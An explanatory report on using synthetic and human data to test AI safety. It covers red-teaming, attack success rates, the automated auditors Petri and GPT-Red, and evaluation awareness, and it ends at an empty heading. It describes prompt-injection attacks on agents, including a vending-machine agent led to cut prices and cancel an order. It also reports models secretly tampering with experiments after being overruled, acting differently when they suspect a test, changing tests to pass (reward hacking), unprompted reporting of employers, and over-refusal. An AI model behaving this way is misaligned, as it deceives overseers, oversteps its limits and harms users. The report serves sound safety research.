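# Synthetic data in AI safety testing and training: where it helps and where human data is needed

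## What synthetic data is and what a safety test can show

Synthetic data is data generated by a model, program or simulator rather than recorded from real events. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to train and test their systems. For example, one language model writes questions, plays a difficult customer or fills a database with imaginary patients, and engineers observe how another system responds. Safety testers rely on synthetic data because the failures that worry them most are often rare, private or too dangerous to wait for. Human data comes from people and includes real conversations, hand-written prompts, expert judgements and the results of studies with participants. Testers need it to check whether synthetic data resembles the real world.

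Messages from people in serious trouble are hard to collect from real chatbot conversations. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test for medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Most of them presumably ask about ordinary things, but a few are in serious trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A tester would need to draw about ten million messages at random to collect a thousand such cases, and would then have to recognise them. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

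Studies with volunteers do not easily fill the gap. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients of a Boston clinic chat with AMIE, Google's diagnostic system, before their appointments. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. But the study admitted only patients whom clinic staff had judged not to need emergency care, and it excluded mental health complaints. Those exclusions were responsible, but they mean the study does not show what AMIE would do in an emergency. To test that, a person or a model has to write the emergency cases.

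### Kinds of synthetic data

Rewritten real examples stay closest to actual events. For *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026), researchers took 13 incidents from a public database of AI mishaps and had a small language model write five user prompts for each, for a total of 65 unsafe prompts. A model can also write prompts from a specification, without basing them on a particular event. Nour and Weilnhammer (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, produced 112 psychiatric case descriptions this way, ranging from routine to emergency, and clinicians verified the process. Each chatbot received each case as a single message.

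Testers simulate whole conversations to check whether a chatbot asks the right follow-up question, because a single message cannot test this. *SIM-UT* (2026) used an artificial user to chat with three health assistants that real people reach through WhatsApp. In one conversation, the artificial user is vague about which medicines it takes, and the assistant has to decide whether a lung rehabilitation programme is safe for that user.

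Artificial records are tables that imitate the statistics of real ones. GovTech Singapore's *What is Synthetic Data?* lists health records and laboratory results among its examples. Executable environments are software in which an AI system can take actions as well as produce text. A tester might build a mock hospital booking system with invented patients, run an AI agent in it, and have a program check afterwards whether the agent booked the right appointment or deleted someone else's.

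*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2025) distinguishes transformed data (collected records that have been altered, often to hide identities), augmented data (collected records that have been extended to repair gaps) and simulated data, which rests almost entirely on background knowledge. The paper argues that the amount of real data used is at most half of what matters when comparing these kinds. All three are only as reliable as the assumptions about the world that went into them. A simulator of a board game or of falling objects can be reliable with almost no collected data, because people know the rules. No comparable rules describe how a frightened person types, so simulated patients deserve more suspicion than simulated board games.

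### Kinds of human data

Production data, the records of how people use a deployed system, contains real questions in their real proportions. Companies hold most of it, but outsiders can ask users to donate theirs. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) did this for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collecting 202,590 ChatGPT conversations, 15,555 of them about health, from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Real data can also be unrepresentative. These volunteers came from a crowdwork platform and do not represent their countries.

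Tester-written prompts come mostly from red-teaming, in which people search for a system's failures by acting as adversaries or troublesome users. Expert labels are qualified people's judgements of what a system did. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI, and agreement between them ranged from 71% to 77%, so even expert labels are an imperfect standard. Of these sources, only participant studies, such as the AMIE trial, are designed to follow what happens to people, including whether they trusted the system and what their doctors thought of it.

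Many tests combine both kinds of data. In the psychiatric study, a model helped write the cases, and clinicians rated how urgent they were.

### Why teams generate their test cases

In practice, the main reasons for using synthetic data are cost and speed. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 29 AI practitioners and responsible-AI experts. One who built automated red-teaming tools said that a hired security expert could spend forty-five minutes with a system to get a single sample. Others said they had to produce thousands of prompts and test models on them within a few weeks, in organisations that gave evaluation fewer resources than training.

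Privacy is another reason to use synthetic data. One interviewee's team had to delete customer feedback after 30 days but could keep a synthetic version of it for longer. The interviewees considered the law on this a grey area, and GovTech Singapore warns that synthetic data offers no formal guarantee of privacy on its own. A third reason is leakage. Published test questions end up in the training data of later models, and a model may score well because it has seen the answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes generated, single-use test cases as a remedy.

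The strongest argument for synthetic tests is that they avoid exposing people to possible harm. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), a paper on AI in mental health care, compares them to laboratory tests on cell cultures, which are poor copies of a human body but can reveal a harmful compound before anyone takes it. The comparison is fair, but it also implies that passing a synthetic test justifies only further testing, just as nobody prescribes a compound on cell-culture evidence alone. The same paper recommends combining synthetic scenarios with small samples of real, de-identified transcripts.

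### The parts of a test

The target model is the system under test. The generator is the model or program that writes the cases, and the judge is the model or rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. In the simplest arrangement, the generator writes a message from a man with crushing chest pain, the target model answers, and the judge checks whether the answer tells him to call an ambulance. If the test runs over several turns, a simulated user, which is a model instructed or trained to play the human side, replies to the target model. The judge's scores are also synthetic data, although several practitioners whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed did not at first think of them as data.

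Developers can use much the same setup to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rewards some attempts more than others, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A reinforcement learning environment combines the task, a world to act in and the scoring rule. An error in the judge produces a wrong score in a test, but in training it affects what the model learns. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that developers can also train the target model against the test prompts that exposed a failure. A good score on those prompts afterwards is weak evidence that the model is safe in general.

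### Four claims

Philosophers of measurement disagree about what can be called valid. On one view, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls argument-based, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. This view suits safety testing because people use the same result for very different purposes. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that one must judge evidence against a particular claim and that stronger claims need more evidence. Four claims come up often.

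One genuine, repeatable failure establishes the possibility claim, which is that a system can fail in a given way. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a study from the research arm of a security company, points out that no number of clean results can show that a system is incapable of a rare failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same warning about red teams that find nothing.

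The comparison claim is that system A is safer than system B. Testers usually base it on attack success rates, the share of attack goals they achieved against each system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the comparison is valid only if the rates measure the same thing and measure it accurately. They liken comparing rates that measure different things to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A different number of tries against each system is enough to make the rates measure different things. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, shows that an attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

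The rate claim is that a failure happens in a certain share of real uses. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergency cases. The cases were written vignettes, so the figure is a failure rate for the vignettes, not for real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the proportion of passes and fails. When it weighted failure rates by how common each kind of request is in real use, systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

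The outcome claim is that people who use a system end up better or worse off. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes Ibrahim and colleagues, who argue that evaluations can measure what a model does but not how it affects people's perception and behaviour.

A hypothetical example shows how much these claims differ. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 messages written as if by people in a medical emergency, of which 900 describe the symptoms clearly and 100 describe them vaguely. Testers give each message once to each of two chatbots, and a judge assesses every reply correctly.

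| | Failures on 900 clear messages | Failures on 100 vague messages | Failure rate in the test | Failure rate if 70% of real emergencies are vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 (1%) | 21 (21%) | 3% | 15% |
| System B | 45 (5%) | 10 (10%) | 5.5% | 8.5% |

Any one of these failures, if testers can reproduce it, proves that the system can miss an emergency. System A is also the safer of the two on these messages. But if 70% of people in real emergencies write vaguely, system A's failure rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 21%, or 15%, and system B is safer at 8.5%. Testers can learn that 70% only from real messages, not from the 1,000 in the test. The failure rate over all conversations also depends on how often emergencies occur. If one conversation in ten thousand is an emergency, system A would fail 15 times in every million conversations.

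Kaur calculates that zero failures in 520 independent prompts would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.57% for prompts of the same kind. This result would set no limit on the failure rate for other kinds of prompts unless the tester could show how the test relates to real use.

Outcomes also depend on what users do. They may call an ambulance even if system A gives them the wrong advice, or may not act on the right advice. To find out whether the chatbot leaves its users better off, researchers have to track them and compare them with similar people who didn't use it.

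### Mismatch, low variety and circularity

The problem in the example was a mismatch between the generated cases and those the system receives in use. Generated cases can appear in the wrong proportions, as the vague messages did, or be ones that hardly anyone would send. A red-teaming practitioner told Kapania and colleagues that the average user does not ask how to make a bomb, and that everyday questions, such as those about coworkers, are more likely to bring out subtler harms. Generated cases may also omit what a user said in the past. Advice to fast is harmless to most adults but risky for someone who mentioned an ulcer three weeks ago. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave an automatic judge what users had disclosed earlier, about one in four conversations that had looked safe were rated unsafe.

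Low variety means that many generated cases are near-copies of a few. One team in the interview study wanted prompts that reflected a range of social and cultural identities, but found that "all the responses were about tacos" because the generator's instructions inadvertently included a single example that mentioned Mexican food. Repetition makes a test less informative than its number of prompts suggests. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a template. For 1,000 prompts from 40 templates, with 25 prompts each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the test provides about as much information as 294 independent prompts.

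A safety test becomes circular when the model under test comes from the same family as the model that wrote the cases. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the danger as shared blind spots. For example, a generator that doesn't link jaw pain and nausea to heart attacks won't write that case, so a target model from the same family that would have missed it passes the test. A nurse who has seen such a heart attack can quickly write the missing case if asked. Judge models can introduce the same circularity. One practitioner in the interview study filtered a model's synthetic data by that model's own confidence in it, and acknowledged that the logic was circular.

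## Writing stress tests with models and with human testers

Stress tests put a system in difficult, hostile or unusual situations to see whether it fails. Language models now write many of these tests, and people write others. A careful team works in much the same order either way. It writes a specification, collects real incidents, produces the cases, removes near-copies, has people check the rest, and runs the test together with harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones.

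### From a specification to a finished test

Stanford AIMS Lab describes a test specification with four parts: the categories of failure, the minimum number of cases in each, the spread of difficulty, and the scoring rule. For a pharmacy chain testing a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, the categories might be dangerous doses, dangerous drug combinations, and messages that hint at self-harm.

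The minimum number of cases depends on how rare a failure the team wants to catch. Kaur calculates that if the chatbot fails on 1% of the prompts in a category, a team needs 299 independent prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. A team with a fixed budget must choose between covering many categories and covering a few well. Teams that use human testers face the same choice. Stanford AIMS Lab compares 50 testers who spend an hour each on a wide range of attacks with five experts who spend ten hours each on a single category. The 50 testers cover more kinds of failure, while the experts produce harder cases. A test needs some hard cases because attacks that nearly every model resists don't distinguish good models from very good ones.

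Teams often neglect the scoring rule. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. It then applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Part of the spread arose because some evaluators counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success, while others counted only replies that could plausibly hurt someone. The pharmacy's rule would have to say, for example, whether an accurate answer about doses is a failure when the person asking has hinted at suicide.

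A specification should also state what the test leaves out. Only 34% of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed did so.

Real incidents come next, since they tie the generated cases to harms that have happened. However, Gaikwad (2026) points out in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. A pharmacy chain in Kenya would therefore probably learn more from its own pharmacists than from these databases.

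The team then has to tell a model, or a group of people, what to write. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much the wording matters. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers, had a model rewrite them into 45 versions, and ran 22,500 automated attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. When the instructions defined the harm, the success rate was 15.1%, compared with 18.7% when they did not, perhaps because a formal definition makes a refusal more likely. These two results are only suggestive, because the examples and definitions came from the original five texts, which also differed in other ways.

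The evidence on subject matter is stronger because the researchers varied it deliberately. Naming a different type of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching to a different target model (1.31). If a test finds few failures of one kind, its instructions may have steered the testers toward other kinds.

Models and people both repeat themselves when they write tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in attacking AI agents. The organisers removed duplicate entries, then kept at most nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model with a type of behaviour, which left 2,679 attacks on 41 behaviours. A cap like this stops one popular trick from dominating the test.

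Someone then has to read the cases, because prompts labeled harmful sometimes aren't. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that an earlier study had presented as violations of AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged one of the ten prompts about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The earlier study had reported success rates of over 80% in this category and treated them as a sign of weak safeguards. Counting answers to harmless questions as safety failures makes a chatbot look less safe than it is.

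The opposite mistake is to reward a chatbot for refusing everything. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends adding harmless questions that look like the harmful ones and counting refusals to them as errors. For every prompt from someone who wants to misuse painkillers, the pharmacy could add one from a parent who finds an open packet and asks how many tablets would be dangerous for a toddler. A chatbot that refuses both would pass only the misuse prompt.

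### How NodeSyn turns a taxonomy into prompts

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name, also spelled NodeSynth, that automates much of this procedure. The system starts from a broad topic such as self-harm and builds a taxonomy, or tree of increasingly narrow subtopics. A language model proposes the first two levels and experts correct them. Experts disagreed so much about the third level that writing it by hand for every new test was impractical, so the team trained a model on 2,576 expert-made examples to write it. Reviewers found 88% of its output accurate, up from 60% before the training.

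A model with web search then looks for papers and reports about each subtopic and notes which countries and social groups they mention. Finally, a template combines the subtopic with these details, a type of user and a purpose, and a model writes the prompt from the filled-in template. Every prompt keeps its labels, so testers can see which subtopics and groups account for the failures.

The researchers compared NodeSyn's prompts with prompts that a language model wrote without a taxonomy and with prompts from published human-written collections. They sent all the prompts to four unnamed mainstream models. A medical answer failed if it gave no warning and did not say the adviser was an AI. A self-harm answer failed if an automatic judge rated it harmful or risky, for instance because it offered no sources of help.

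| Topic and target model | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn, two levels | NodeSyn, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, model A | 20.3% | 9.0% | 23.6% | 26.7% |
| Medical advice, model B | 31.8% | 5.1% | 26.2% | 32.3% |
| Medical advice, model C | 17.5% | 6.9% | 26.7% | 31.3% |
| Medical advice, model D | 24.9% | 5.1% | 23.0% | 28.8% |
| Self-harm, model A | 15.9% | 14.0% | 22.6% | 25.5% |
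| Self-harm, model B | 8.9% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| Self-harm, model C | 1.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% | 9.9% |
| Self-harm, model D | 4.8% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 14.6% |

The paper's headline figure, a failure rate five times that of human-written prompts, comes from model C on self-harm. For model B on medical advice, the two rates are almost the same. The human-written self-harm prompts came from research on detecting suicidal posts in online forums, and the people who wrote them were presumably not trying to make a chatbot fail. NodeSyn did better than existing collections of human text, which are easier to beat than a human red team working on the same models.

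Rashid and colleagues tested where the gain came from with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes. Adding the third level of the taxonomy raised the average failure rate from 24.9% to 29.8% on medical advice and from 13.8% to 16.5% on self-harm. But the two-level version was already far ahead of the generic prompts, which averaged about 6.5% on medical advice, so most of the gain must come from something that both versions of NodeSyn share. That could be the expert-checked upper levels, the search for evidence or the template. The paper reports no version without the search, so it doesn't show whether grounding the prompts in evidence made them more effective.

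A higher failure rate also probably doesn't always mean a better test. Questions about malpractice liability were among the largest sources of medical failures, but a chatbot that explains liability without a medical disclaimer poses little danger. Kaur argues more generally that an attack can't help a tester distinguish safe models from unsafe ones if it works equally often on both, however high its success rate.

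### Automated auditors

Using human testers and using models to write attacks at scale both date from 2022. Ganguli and colleagues had people talk to a language model and try to make it behave badly, while Perez and colleagues trained one language model to write attacks on another. Human testers could already produce a lot of material. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) lists a 2022 Anthropic dataset with about 38,000 human-generated comparisons.

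Newer tools generate whole situations. One is Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher gives it seed instructions, which are short, plain-language descriptions of a situation to explore. In one seed, the target model might work as an assistant inside a company and come across evidence of wrongdoing. An auditor model makes a plan and invents the company, its documents and its software tools. It then plays the user over many turns and makes up the results whenever the target model uses a tool. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts for traits such as deception or flattery, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

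Anthropic's first trial used 111 seeds on 14 models. In some scenarios, models tried to report their fictional employer to outsiders. The researchers changed one element of the story at a time and found that models tried this more often when they had more freedom to act, when the company's leaders were complicit, and when the wrongdoing was more serious. Some models tried to report a company even when the supposed wrongdoing was putting sugar in candy. Researchers would find it hard to learn this from a list of single prompts, because the behaviour depends on the details of the story.

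People still write and revise the seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends brainstorming widely, including from real incidents, then drafting rough seeds and trying them on a few models. Older models are useful for testing whether a seed can bring out the behaviour because they misbehave more readily. The researcher then reads the transcripts and rewrites the seed if the auditor behaved oddly.

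The second version has 181 seeds. Anthropic ran each one with two different auditors and had three judges score every transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per target model. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparison with one another, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds happen to encourage a given behaviour. A model's deception score therefore does not estimate how often it deceives people in use. Some models also state in their reasoning that they are being tested, which makes good scores harder to trust.

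Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, measures how often and how strongly a model shows a single behaviour. The researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates many different scenarios to test for it. Petri is better suited to exploring what a new model might do.

### When attack success rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two attack success rates measure the same thing only if they are based on the same kinds of attack goal, the same definition of success and the same rule for combining repeated tries.

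Their main example is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The older method got one reply to each prompt, while the new method got 392, eight from each of 49 settings of the target model. Only the most promising of those replies had to succeed. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98% (1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98), without any improvement in the attack.

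Testers cannot correct for this afterwards by applying the formula to an average. If half the prompts in a test have a 2% chance of success on each try and the other half have none, the average is still 1%. But after 392 tries the success rate is about 50%, because the second half never succeeds. A proper conversion needs each prompt's chance of success. It is easier to give every method the same number of tries from the start.

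Even then, a new method needs a sensible baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 prompts mentioned above to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 times without any attack technique. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. The best attack method in the earlier study had reached 88% with about as many tries, though a slightly different judge scored it. Both figures are probably too high, because some of the prompts were harmless.

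The measurement can also be inaccurate, even when every model gets the same prompts and the same number of tries. In the study by Wan and colleagues, one evaluator rated Llama 2 more vulnerable than its successor Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while another rated it less vulnerable on the same replies (3.5% against 7.7%). One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and found little difference between the models. Wan and colleagues suggest reporting results under more than one evaluator, which takes little extra work and would have exposed the problem.

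### People against machines

A fair comparison of human and automated red-teaming would use the same targets and the same amount of effort for both. Two recent comparisons used the same targets, but neither equalised effort.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a public platform run by their company, Dreadnode. Crucible offers 30 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a secret it has instructions to keep. Users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they took on, and users who worked by hand solved 47.6%. But automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, eight attempts would succeed at least once about 8% of the time and 472 attempts about 99%, so the number of attempts alone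 could explain a gap this large. Users also chose their own method, and those able to write a script may already have been more skilled. More than half of the cases the study counted as automated included some manual work.

When people succeeded, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated attacks. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that part of the reason is that people tend not to automate challenges they can solve by hand in two minutes.

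The stronger evidence for using models to write attacks comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model of the same name to attack other models. The model specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. During training, GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defending models earned them for resisting and finishing their original task. The researchers then took scenarios from a 2025 contest in which people had attacked AI agents, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it had to write a single attack without practice. GPT-Red, which could rehearse against the target before submitting, did much better than either.

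GPT-Red also worked outside such contests. It got the AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product for sale at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI spent roughly as much compute on training GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of one of its recent production models, and no contestant had anything comparable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two more reasons to be cautious when comparing automated attackers with contestants. Open contests attract beginners as well as experts, so the average contestant's results understate what skilled people can do. Human attempts are also far more expensive than automated ones, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of which side is more efficient. On present evidence, automated attackers find more working attacks than contest participants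 do for the same goals. Nobody has yet shown how they compare with a good expert on the same budget.

Human-written attacks also become outdated. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the contest's human attacks against the later GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained with GPT-Red's help, none worked. GPT-Red, which could adapt to the new model, still succeeded in a small share of attempts, below 4%. Testing only with old prompts would have made the problem look solved. Developers still use human testers, however. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest ran again several times in 2026, most recently in August, with new attacks each time.

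### What to ask human testers for

Models have done best as testers when people gave them a list of goals. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may find kinds of scenario or attack that GPT-Red would not. Gaikwad proposes measuring how thoroughly a test searches a given list of harms separately from how quickly new kinds of harm are added to the list. He draws a comparison with cryptography, where researchers spent about two decades on the mathematics of codes, but a 1993 survey found that almost all cash machine fraud exploited faulty implementation and human procedures instead.

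His claim that automation cannot extend the list from within goes too far. Yu and colleagues found only two benchmarks out of 210 that looked for wholly unforeseen failures, but one of them used tests written by a language model. Because so few benchmarks look for new kinds of failure, finding them is still a good use of people's time, but testers need the freedom to do it. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that human expertise depends on testers keeping control over their work, and that relying too much on automation can erode it. A tester who only fills quotas in existing categories is unlikely to discover a new one. Part of each session should therefore be open-ended, and testers should be able to report something worrying that fits no category.

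Local and cultural knowledge is hard to automate. Gaikwad ran 75 standard harmful requests on a small open model in English and got no unsafe answers. A program then translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and 35 of the 375 translations got unsafe answers. The numbers are small, an automatic classifier labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked its labels. The experiment also shows that a program can find some of these failures once somebody thinks of trying other languages. But translation loses slang, euphemisms, and religious and political references, which may be what makes a message dangerous in a particular place. Native speakers can write prompts that use them and tell whether the answers would do harm.

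Experts are needed both to write cases and to judge the answers. Wan and colleagues noticed while labelling responses that someone who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Testers without medical training may likewise accept false medical claims. The pharmacy could ask its pharmacists which dangerous mix-ups they see at the counter and which of the chatbot's answers would worry them, and have a model write the several hundred variations of each mix-up.

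## Making tests realistic: invented scenarios and replayed conversations

A generated case can describe the right danger and still give a misleading result if the target model recognises it as a test, because the model may then behave differently than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Some testers have tried to prevent it by making their invented scenarios look more like real use. Others take real conversations and have the target model write the next reply.

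### Awareness can change behaviour in either direction

Anthropic's latest models often notice that they are being tested. In automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model rated the findings. In 43% of transcripts, the readings suggested that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. For three earlier Claude models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic published little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

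The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew about the test. When Anthropic has reduced Claude models' awareness of being tested, misbehaviour has tended to rise, which fits this worry.

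Other models don't fit this pattern. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, saw more open suspicion from Meta's Muse Spark than from any earlier model. Muse Spark named Apollo in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning planted opportunities to misbehave. It still took covert actions, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of its invented scenarios, an AI agent at a fictional lab objects to an experiment and its managers overrule it. Gemini secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It also wrote in 12 of the runs that the situation might be a test, more often than any other model. It tampered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so the suspicion may have made little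 difference, but 20 runs are too few to tell.

Both patterns have plausible explanations. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects someone to read the transcript, or worse because it assumes no real person will get hurt. Since this suspicion could shift the score in either direction, a tester can't correct for it by adding a safety margin.

### Measuring realism

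Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but a model may notice the test without mentioning it. They can also show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it is real, though this produces false alarms. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes labelled real coding sessions as tests with high confidence.

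They preferred a measure called the realism win rate. A judge model compares an invented transcript with a real one and has to pick the real one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it wrongly picks the invented transcript, so 50% means the judge does no better than chance.

The win rate depends heavily on the real transcripts in the comparison. If they are all routine coding sessions, the judge can pick the less dramatic transcript as the real one. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake the harmful ones for tests. An invented scenario about a harmful request could therefore score well below 50% even if it were a perfect copy of a real one.

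A model this suspicious will sometimes mistake real use for a test. When Kissane and colleagues gave real harmful requests to Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, about 1% of responses mentioned being tested. Awareness distorts a test to the extent that the model is more suspicious of a request there than it would be if a real user sent it.

### Improving invented scenarios

In Petri, the auditing tool described in the previous section, an auditor model invents the whole situation around the target model. For the second version, Anthropic added a realism classifier, a model that checks each message the auditor is about to send. If a message looks implausible, the classifier sends it back to be rewritten before the target model sees it. Researchers also revised the seed instructions by hand, adding specific names and places, removing wording that hinted at a lack of oversight, and moving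 the opportunities to misbehave to later in the conversation.

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of clues that a scenario is a test. Some come from the environment, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results or a user who behaves oddly, and testers can remove these without changing what they are testing. Others come from the task itself. For example, to test whether a model will misuse access to secret files, testers have to give it that access, even if that looks suspicious.

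On Claude models, the new seeds and the classifier together cut the rate of awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone. Most kinds of misbehaviour stayed at similar rates, but several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found a likely reason: some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave now that it was less obvious. A lower score of this kind is not evidence that the model is safer. Anyone who makes a test more realistic should check that the target model still reaches the decision the test is about.

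Another way to make tests more realistic is to make the simulated user write more like a person. One experiment used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers showed a base model (one trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant) many real opening messages, each with a short description, then had it write new messages to fit new descriptions. They let Petri's auditor use this generator in 50 audits for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

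The first messages fooled the judge 47% of the time, up from 23%, but whole transcripts were no more convincing than before. Odd user behaviour came up in 7% of the judge's explanations of how it had spotted invented transcripts, down from 21%. The explanations still often mentioned a harmful theme or a story that developed too neatly. One said that a real mental health crisis rarely unfolds so tidily.

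The harmful theme is hard to remove, and the judge counted it against real conversations too. The judge rarely counted a tidy plot against real conversations, so the plot is probably the better thing to fix. Real users change the subject, repeat themselves and leave without saying goodbye. An auditor with up to 30 turns to bring out one behaviour has little reason to do any of this.

Kissane and colleagues had more success with coding agents. They gave Petri's auditor a library of real instructions, tools and code to copy or adapt instead of inventing its own. In five scenarios, the target model had to fix a bug, but one of the automatic tests was impossible to pass and the user had told it not to change the tests. A model that changes them anyway is reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designer did not intend. The real materials raised the average realism win rate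 from 4.6% to 32.8%.

Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the realistic versions as in the original ones. This is mildly reassuring about older, less realistic tests of this behaviour, but the result covers only one model and one kind of cheating. A model might also change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is not in a test, and a win rate of 32.8% is far too low to suggest such certainty.

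In one scenario, the target model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Adding real materials left the win rate near zero, because the story itself was recognizable as a test. Rewriting the scenario with more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only slightly more, to 19.3%.

Testers can also make messages more realistic by spending more computing power on each one. In a later project, the auditor drafted a message, the target model criticised its realism, and the auditor revised it. The target model then chose the most realistic of several versions. This roughly tripled the realism win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and halved the models' expressed awareness of being tested. The win rate was still below 50%, and steady gains required exponentially more computing power. The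 method also relies on the target model to give honest advice about how to deceive it.

The two Claude models behaved slightly worse in the more realistic audits, and GPT-5.5 behaved slightly better. The researchers suspect the revisions changed more than realism. The audits became subtler and more gradual, which may have made the Claude models more likely to give in to the user. For GPT-5.5, the revised scenarios may have been less harmful. This problem affects most studies of awareness, because it is hard to make a scenario more believable without changing what happens in it.

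The same project also used a similar amount of computing power to run longer audits, with up to 235 turns and several attempts at each scenario. These found more bad behaviour than the realistic audits did. Longer audits are currently the better choice for a team that wants to know whether a model can fail in some way. Realism matters more when a team wants to be reassured by an audit that finds no bad behaviour.

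### Replaying real conversations

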